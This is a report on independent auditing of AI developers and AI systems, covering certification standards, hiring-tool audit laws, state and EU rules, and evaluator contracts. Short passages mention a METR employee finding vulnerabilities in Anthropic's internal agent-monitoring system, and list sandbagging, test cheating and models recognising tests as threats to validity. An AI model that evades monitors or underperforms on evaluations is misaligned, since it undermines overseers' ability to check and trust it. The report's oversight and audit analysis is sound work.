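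Another METR review shows that an outsider with access to confidential material can disagree with the developer. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion doesn't imply that the risk was high. An accountant would likewise distinguish a statement that lacks evidence from one that the evidence contradicts.

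Evaluators have had deeper access on two visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the investigation at OpenAI. Both involved the kind of inside access that AAL-2 requires, but each lasted no more than a few weeks and covered a narrow range of activity.

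The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic's head has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Such an arrangement could last longer than an AAL-2 audit, but it would reach AAL-3 only if the evaluators could examine any part of the company they chose.

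No published engagement fully meets the description of AAL-2, even though its projected date of early to mid-2026 has passed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still work without uniform rules. In September, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a short AAL-1 engagement would seem to satisfy that wording. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts will advise California's governor in November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

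### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already obtain certificates for their AI work, but these cover how the work is managed. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The organisation decides what its management system covers, for example the whole company or a single product line, and a certificate applies only within that scope.

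The standard requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must choose suitable controls, for example on data quality or testing, and justify leaving out any control that the standard lists. It also has to audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard does not set a minimum score for any model.

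Model M's developer could therefore hold a valid certificate whether the model solved 23% or 37% of the cyber tasks. A certification auditor might ask who chose the 30% threshold, whether staff ran the tests the company's procedures require, and who approved the release. If staff had skipped a required test, the auditor would record a nonconformity. But the auditor wouldn't normally run the 200 tasks or judge whether 2 million tokens was enough.

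The audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In the first, auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but for a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. People who were not on the audit team decide whether to grant the certificate. A certificate usually lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit a year.

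ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. Their staff must understand AI technology and its risks well enough to judge a client's management system, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. These rules should make it harder for a generalist to certify an AI developer by working through a checklist, but the audit still doesn't test the developer's models.

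Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that checks certifiers, had accredited Schellman. The certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system. It does not certify that the company's model, Claude, behaves safely or that the test results in the company's system cards are correct. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the original audit could not have been required to meet that standard.

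### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard applies to a particular agent, such as one that answers customers' questions. An auditor reviews the controls around the agent, and outside specialists test how it behaves, including whether it produces harmful answers, invents facts or misuses its tools.

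| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A management system within a stated boundary | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who sets the standard | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Who audits | A certification body, such as Schellman | An audit firm, such as Schellman |
| Who tests the AI's behaviour | Nobody, as a routine part of certification | Outside specialists, at least every three months |
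| Who accredits the auditor | An accreditation body separate from ISO and IEC | AIUC |

A business that wants to use the agent will probably learn more about its behaviour from AIUC-1, though the tests depend on the same choices as any other evaluation. If a company built a customer-service agent on Model M, a certificate for that agent would not show whether the model was below its cyber threshold, because an attacker would not be using the product, with its restricted tools and filters.

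AIUC's roles also affect how much weight to give the certificate. A company that insures agents may have to pay for their failures, so it has a reason to find faults before customers do. But if AIUC also sets the rules, accredits the auditors and benefits from selling more certificates, it has a reason not to make the standard too hard to meet. ISO/IEC 42001 separates these roles more clearly, although the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

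### The PIP breast implants

A breast implant scandal shows how far a certified system can diverge from the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a certificate for its quality system from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. European law required such certification before the company could sell its implants. PIP nevertheless filled many of them with a cheaper silicone gel that regulators had not approved. By the time French inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

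TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the unapproved gel from inspectors, and a French court convicted him of aggravated fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left liability mostly to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland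 negligent in a case brought by other women.

The European ruling shows why a patient and a certifier could understand the same certificate so differently. A patient might reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked the gel, but the law did not generally require the certifier to do so. Comparing the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it made would have been a simple check, much like checking transcripts against token usage, and could have raised suspicion.

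PIP deceived its certifier, and the case shows that following the audit procedure may not be enough to catch a company that prepares for each visit. It is only one fraud, so it can't show how often certified systems produce bad products. European law now requires certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't routinely include unannounced visits or product tests, so a developer that wanted to hide an untested model from its certifier would usually know when the auditors were coming.

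### Why certify a management system at all?

Developers change their models often, so a test result may be out of date within weeks. A certifier that examines how a company tests and approves every model is checking procedures that also apply to the next one. The annual visits give the company a reason to keep those procedures working after it is certified.

Many of the failures described so far were procedural. The evaluator Irregular told models that they had no internet connection when they did. Anthropic gave METR a mistaken answer about how it had trained a model. A company that has to assign responsibility for checking such details, keep records of the checks and investigate mistakes should make fewer mistakes. Testing one more model would not correct the habits that led to them. Brundage and colleagues also argue that knowing how a company is governed helps an auditor judge how far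 to trust the company's other evidence.

ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets an organisation decide which risks it accepts. Model M's developer could set its threshold at 60% instead of 30%, document its reasons, follow every procedure and keep its certificate. The certifier could object if the company had ignored a risk it was required to consider, but the standard sets no threshold for the certifier to enforce. A careful developer and a more reckless one could therefore hold the same certificate, because each followed its own rules.

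A customer choosing between the models would need the certificate's stated scope, the developers' risk criteria and a separate test of each model. The certificate could give the customer some confidence that Model M's developer keeps proper test records and acts on bad results, but someone would still have to run the tasks to establish the 74 passes.

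## What audits under the law are asked to establish

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges a company against a standard the company chose to adopt. Several laws now require outside checks or regulate who may carry them out, and their requirements differ widely.

| Law | What the auditor examines | Criteria | What the auditor reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | How a hiring tool treats different sexes and races | No pass mark | Selection rates and impact ratios | The employer may use the tool for a year, whatever the ratios |
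| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | How a very large online platform behaves | The platform's duties under the Act | An opinion on compliance | The platform must respond to any criticism |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls for an AI system | State law | Results, deficiencies and limits of the audit | A court may consider the audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A large AI developer's compliance | The developer's own framework, at least | A report, with a public summary | The state can fine violations |
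| EU AI Act, code of practice | A powerful model's abilities and safeguards | The developer's own risk criteria | Test results | The results help to show compliance |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | A "high-risk" AI system | The Act's requirements | A certificate, if an outside body takes part | The provider may sell the system |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers employers that use software to score or select people for jobs and promotions. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" (New York City, 2021). The audit must test the tool's "disparate impact", meaning whether it favours some sexes or races over others.

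The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men (30%) and 78 of the women (26%). The impact ratio for women is 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

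American regulators often compare this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8. They generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but the benchmark is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.87, which is above the benchmark. The ratio would have been 0.79 if 71 women had been selected instead of 78.

Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths benchmark or any other. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The auditor therefore has to calculate and report the results, but doesn't have to conclude whether the tool is fair.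 By contrast, Model M's developer had a threshold of 30% that an auditor could compare with the score.

The city's rules also leave much of the method open. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment". But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors still have to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

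### Few published audits

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use such a tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023 as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The searches and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

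The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance by counting for more than any other single factor. If two employers use the same software differently, only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it decides. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can't tell compliance from violation.

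The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to keep bad results private. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Some auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The study drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had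 failed to create an effective auditing regime.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found errors in the city's reviews of employers' compliance and problems in how it handled complaints. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the audits that the law requires, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

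### Missing, pooled and invented data

For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

That figure is more compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 than it looks, because the two studies counted different things. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. The comparison is only approximate because a single report can cover several audits.

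The bigger problem is missing data. Candidates often don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves those candidates out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In some audits, it was missing for more than half of them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing candidates could change each ratio. In the example above, suppose another 60 people applied without stating their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for women would be 78 out of 360, and the ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.72. If it selected all 60, the ratio would rise to 1.28, in women's favour.

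Among published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing candidates belong to one group. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they instead assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 26 of the 60 in the example would be women, and if the tool rejected all of them, the ratio would be just under 0.80. The calculation gives limits, so it doesn't show that 28% of the tools were actually below the benchmark.

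Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that this rule removed 20% of the impact ratios in the reports they examined, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The statistical reason is sound, but the audits then provide little evidence of whether the tools treat these groups fairly.

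An audit may not describe the employer that publishes it, because the rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer's own candidates may make up little or none of the total. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less favoured sex, but the pooled ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for a worked example that appears to merge data in this way, and argues that auditors should also calculate ratios for each position.

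An auditor may use test data if there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the reports did. One audit generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, so it could not have revealed how the tool treats anyone. Another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

The law has no pass mark, but one auditor passed tools under its own standards, including some for which the race or sex of most candidates was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool. The city may eventually have better evidence of its own, because New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

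### The EU's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's report must include an opinion on whether the company complied with the Act's rules, which cover matters such as illegal content, advertising and recommendation algorithms. The opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

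The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits require a separate conclusion on each obligation, with reasonable assurance. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This prevents a company from offsetting a serious failure with good results elsewhere, but the overall opinion is the same whether a company has one failure or 20, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions. If the auditor could not examine something, Article 37 requires the report to explain why.

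Auditors can check some of the obligations against records, such as the duty to publish a report on time. Others require much more judgement. Article 35 requires measures against certain serious risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so an auditor has to decide whether the planned measures meet that standard as well as whether the company carried them out.

If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. Within a month, the company must adopt a report explaining how it will make them, or why it won't and what, if anything, it will do instead. It must later publish this report and the audit report, though it may remove some confidential information. The auditor doesn't impose penalties, but the Commission can investigate the company, decide for itself whether it has broken the law, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

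### California's rules for AI auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. AB 1405 sets rules for auditors, and SB 813 creates an optional government credential for them.

Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which gives the text of the law and its earlier drafts, defines this as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are "necessary for compliance with state law". An earlier draft would instead have had the auditor assess whether the AI system itself met "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law.

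An outsider who reran Model M's 200 tasks and reported only the score would therefore probably not be conducting a covered audit, but one who assessed whether the developer's testing procedures met its duties under state law probably would be.

The most relevant state law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore have to examine whether the developer followed its own framework.

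CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for auditors. From 2029, only a registered auditor may offer or conduct covered audits in California. Auditors may not assess their own work or have an interest that could impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit. The client may pay the auditor a reasonable fee. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but registration isn't an endorsement.

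Each audit report must contain:

- the audit's scope and objectives;
- the results, with the evidence for them;
- suitable measures to correct any deficiency;
- whether the client implemented and followed the internal safety standards that were within the scope;
- the audit's limitations, including gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed statement that the auditor followed the law.

The list doesn't include an overall opinion, such as the DSA's "positive" or "negative", or a judgment on whether the client's internal safety standards are strict enough. An auditor could describe weak standards as a deficiency, but the law doesn't specify how strict they must be. The auditor must give the report to the client, but AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting requirements by following their own professional standards, as long as the report covers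 the required subjects.

The optional credential is for "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. The organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Their expertise could cover much more than compliance, and the law lets them qualify without conducting compliance audits.

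These organisations must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding and governance. The final law omits two requirements found in earlier drafts. One draft would have had the organisations report on whether existing tests and protective measures were adequate to deal with AI risks. Another described minimum compliance standards and separate "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

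The legal benefit to companies also shrank. The first drafts would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe, and a company sued over a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. Under a later draft, a court would have presumed the company had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A law firm writing on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. An audit report that described serious deficiencies might well help the person suing.

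On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. Criteria for the verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. The account on Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the date the register opens. The order also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on whether these organisations should work inside AI companies, and whether they should verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Verification could mean confirming that a developer follows its framework or judging whether the framework is good enough. The second would go well beyond the covered audit that California has defined.

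### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect at the start of 2027. The requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must commission an audit every year from 2028.

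Published summaries describe the audit criteria differently. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor checks compliance with the developer's "Frontier AI Framework". Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit, which could also cover the law's other duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. A developer that followed its framework but concealed an incident might pass the narrower audit and fail the broader one. Neither description has the auditor give a separate opinion on whether the model is safe.

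The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. It must also have suitable experience and receive all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). This right to materials would be stronger than the voluntary access METR has had. Within 30 days, the public must be able to read a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one. The law doesn't give individuals a new right to sue. A critical audit report would presumably help the Attorney General find violations, but the state would still have to prove them.

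Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they are "actually operating as intended". The change matters because a developer may have an excellent written procedure for testing models but skip it when a release is late, and only someone who examines the records will find out. However, the developer still decides what the process is intended to do.

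Other governments may soon follow Illinois. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered officials to study a similar system.

### Outside checks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems separately. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. Developers commit to that if they sign the code of practice, a detailed set of measures that helps them show they comply with the Act.

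Signatories promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. They don't have to certify that the developer followed the code, so an evaluator could do every test well without learning whether the developer had reported its incidents.

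Under the code, signatories must regularly assess whether their framework is adequate for the risks of their models and, separately, whether they have followed it. They make both assessments themselves and send them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then question them, and the Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

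High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit and some safety-critical products. Before a provider can sell one in the EU, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself under a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside certifier, the role TÜV Rheinland played for PIP's breast implants. Notified bodies help assess some biometric systems and certain products that already needed outside certification.

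For hiring tools, New York requires an outside auditor but sets no standard for the tool to meet, while the EU sets requirements but lets the provider decide whether it has met them. The EU's rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported.

### The White House accord

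In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, they committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord could still have some effect, because a company that signed it and then openly refused to hire an auditor would face criticism, and investors or customers might ask to see the audit's results. But a promise to hire an auditor is worth little until the company says what the auditor will examine and against which criteria.

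### Following a framework and having a good one

An audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework doesn't establish whether the framework is any good. Suppose, for example, that Model M's developer made only the first run, in which the model solved 23% of the tasks with 2 million tokens per task, and then released the model without extra safeguards. The table shows what an auditor would find under three possible frameworks.

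| What the framework promises | The auditor's finding |
|---|---|
| "We test every model for cyber risks before release" | Followed |
| "We add safeguards if a model solves 30% of our cyber tasks" | Followed, because the first run was below 30% |
| "We add safeguards if a model solves 30% of our cyber tasks in our best harness, with 20 million tokens each" | Not followed, because the developer never made that run |

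In all three cases, the developer did the same thing and released a model that can in fact solve 37% of the tasks, but only the most careful promise leads to a bad audit result. A company that expects an adherence audit therefore has a reason to make its framework vague or its thresholds high, especially if it can be fined for breaking a promise.

Lawmakers nevertheless have a good reason to let developers write the technical details, because these change too fast for legislation. A statute passed in 2024 might have required 2 million tokens per task, which is too few for recent models, or named a programming test that later proved faulty. Amending a law can take years, while a developer can revise its framework in weeks. Developers also know their own systems far better than regulators do, and a rule written for one company's models may not suit another's.

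Adherence audits have some value even when the framework is weak, because they show whether a company's staff do what it has publicly committed to. Publishing the framework also lets outsiders criticise a high threshold or a missing token budget, and compare one company's commitments with another's. SB 53 requires developers to address certain subjects in their frameworks, so they can't leave out a difficult one. If a developer makes a major change to its framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it.

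But public criticism may not be enough. Developers can keep their thresholds private, as OpenAI did during the gpt-oss review, and most readers would struggle to tell whether 2 million tokens is a reasonable budget. A company that can revise its framework quickly can also weaken it as easily as improve it.

The argument about speed is strongest against laws that fix particular numbers, and much weaker against a general duty to take adequate measures. The DSA doesn't specify which measures platforms must use, but it has auditors assess whether the measures are reasonable and effective. A frontier AI law could similarly require testing methods to suit the claims that developers base on them, and leave the auditor to apply current evidence. An auditor of Model M could then object to a 2-million-token limit even if no statute set a number.

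Such a duty would make the auditor's job harder. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a 30% threshold is low enough, and a company could choose the one it expected to be more lenient. An auditor might also avoid a firm conclusion for fear of a lawsuit. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that outsiders can do this kind of work even without a legal threshold to apply. But Anthropic invited METR to review its reasoning, and a legal duty would also apply to developers that don't want to be reviewed.

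## How the scope of an audit is set and disclosed

Most outside examinations of AI developers still begin with a private contract. The developer usually proposes the question the auditor will examine, and the contract sets how long the auditor has, what it can see, who pays and who must approve the report. These terms limit what the auditor can conclude.

Suppose Model M's developer hires an auditor only to check the grading of the first 200 attempts, and the auditor notices that 90 of the failures stopped at the token cap. Its contract gives it no right to demand a rerun with a higher cap. It can withdraw, ask the developer to widen the audit, or, if the contract lets it publish, tell readers that it saw a problem it could not examine.

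### Who controls the question, the money and the report

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and its mitigations in two stages, and outsiders can support either stage. A developer that brings in an outsider only for the mitigations has therefore chosen not to have the capability result independently checked.

OpenAI gives outside teams more freedom in independent evaluations, where they apply their own methods, than it gave METR in the gpt-oss review. By default, it offers access to models that are public or ready for release. It provides deeper access, such as to a model without refusal training, when the evaluation requires it. Because OpenAI controls the model, an evaluator that disagrees with it about what access is required can only try to persuade it.

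In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. One excerpt lets the evaluator use its work for noncommercial research and publication, provided that it doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission and that OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its reasons for refusing.

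The definition of confidential information matters as much as the approval clause. It includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator produced using them, so a test score from an unreleased model is confidential. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it may need OpenAI's permission to disclose the restrictions it worked under.

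Another, less restrictive excerpt ends confidentiality for most information after two years and lets researchers publish non-commercial results obtained from a generally available version of the technology. An evaluator that found a problem before release could therefore repeat the test on the public model and publish that result, unless the test needed a variant that OpenAI never releases. The excerpts are illustrative and come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator may not have all of these rights.

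OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Evaluators should want the accuracy check because it can catch mistakes. But OpenAI and an evaluator may disagree about whether a sentence is a factual error or an unwelcome judgement, and the approval clause gives OpenAI the final decision.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set common terms. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes the group's AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard, along with some practices of its own.

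| Decision | OpenAI's published terms | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Outside teams use their own methods in independent evaluations | SecureBio decides |
| Access | Public or release-ready models by default, more when the evaluation requires it | SecureBio asks for a version close to the released one and another without safeguards, and tells readers if its access was insufficient |
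| Payment | OpenAI offers it to every assessor, whatever the results | SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve the text in writing | The developer sees the report first and can identify confidential business information |
| Unfavourable findings | The excerpts contain no specific rule | The developer has no authority to redact results to conceal them |

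The last two rows could conflict. SecureBio lets a developer remove confidential information but not bad results, whereas OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes bad results from an unreleased model. An evaluator that wants both OpenAI's access and AEF-1's independence therefore needs a contract that separates bad results from confidential information, for example by listing what the developer may redact and excluding scores from that list. METR obtained something close to this in its study of four developers.

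The influence of payment is harder to remove by contract. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results, and SecureBio refuses any funding that does. These terms remove the most direct financial incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Some evaluators decline OpenAI's money altogether, which weakens their incentive to please the company but doesn't remove it, because they still depend on the company for access.

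Few public audit terms cover widening an audit after it has begun. METR's visit to OpenAI grew from two days to six because OpenAI agreed to extend it. A contract could instead reserve extra time and access for the auditor to use if it finds signs that the audited claim is false. Under such a contract, Model M's auditor could have ordered the rerun itself. The developer's costs would be less predictable, but the developer could cap the extra work and require the auditor to say when it reached the cap.

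### A hiring tool with a stated scope

A 2021 audit of hiring software shows what a public statement of scope can achieve. The start-up pymetrics recommended job candidates based partly on how they played online games. Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited its screening software and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

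The auditors examined whether pymetrics' software correctly applied the four-fifths test for adverse impact, and whether it used candidates' race or sex directly in its predictions. They also looked for ways someone could get around the bias checks, by mistake or on purpose, and examined the company's assumptions about its data. They largely confirmed that the software did what pymetrics claimed.

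The auditors did not examine whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. This was a large exclusion, because a tool that picked candidates at random would usually pass a four-fifths test on a large enough group but would be useless to an employer. The audit supported a claim about how the software handled bias under one legal rule of thumb, but not the claim that the software was a good way to hire.

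Pymetrics paid for the audit under terms that let the researchers publish unfavourable results. Critics objected that the company had paid, that its employees had co-written the paper, and that the chosen test was undemanding. They also worried that pymetrics could advertise the whole product by citing favourable answers to narrow questions.

These objections are serious, and disclosure didn't resolve them. But critics could make them because the paper disclosed its authors, funding and questions. If pymetrics had announced only that a university had audited its software for bias, outsiders would have had much less to criticise.

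### What the reporting templates ask for

NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, starts from the principle that an evaluation result describes a specified AI system under a specified procedure. ISED, a Canadian government department, adds in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should state why they developed an evaluation and which contexts its results apply to. Several groups have turned this kind of advice into lists.

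*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest disclosure list for outside auditors. An audit card covers six things about an evaluation: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what might have compromised their integrity, and who reviewed the work. It also explains the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of a longer report.

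The table compares this with the July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and with the list in OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators.

| Information | Audit cards | International Network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The risk in question and the expected use | The reason for the test, the exact ability measured and what it leaves out | Whether the claim concerns capability, comparison or safeguards |
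| System | Version, components and harness | Version, provider, settings and safeguards | Model, settings, tools, harness and safeguards |
| Effort | Computing, time and staff | Settings tried and number of trials | Tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Threats to validity | Mostly left to guidance on each kind of test | Cheating, contamination, refusals, signs that the model recognised a test | The same, plus sandbagging |
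| The auditors | Expertise and background | Not covered | Not covered |
| Independence | How the developer chose them, conflicts of interest, pay, confidentiality terms | Not covered | Not covered |
| Expiry | Changes that would make the findings obsolete | Not covered | Not covered |

An auditor could follow the Network's guidance without disclosing that the developer paid for the work, and could fill in an audit card without checking whether the model had cheated, so the two lists work better together. The Network's guidance also has a narrower purpose. It covers automated tests of models and excludes tests of safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results.

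*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' own reports, beginning with tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard is meant to show the public what the tests measure, how the developer runs them, and how the results inform its decisions. The templates for outside evaluators cover these decisions only briefly, because outsiders don't make them. To follow STREAM, Model M's developer would have to explain why a score of 23% justified releasing the model without extra safeguards.

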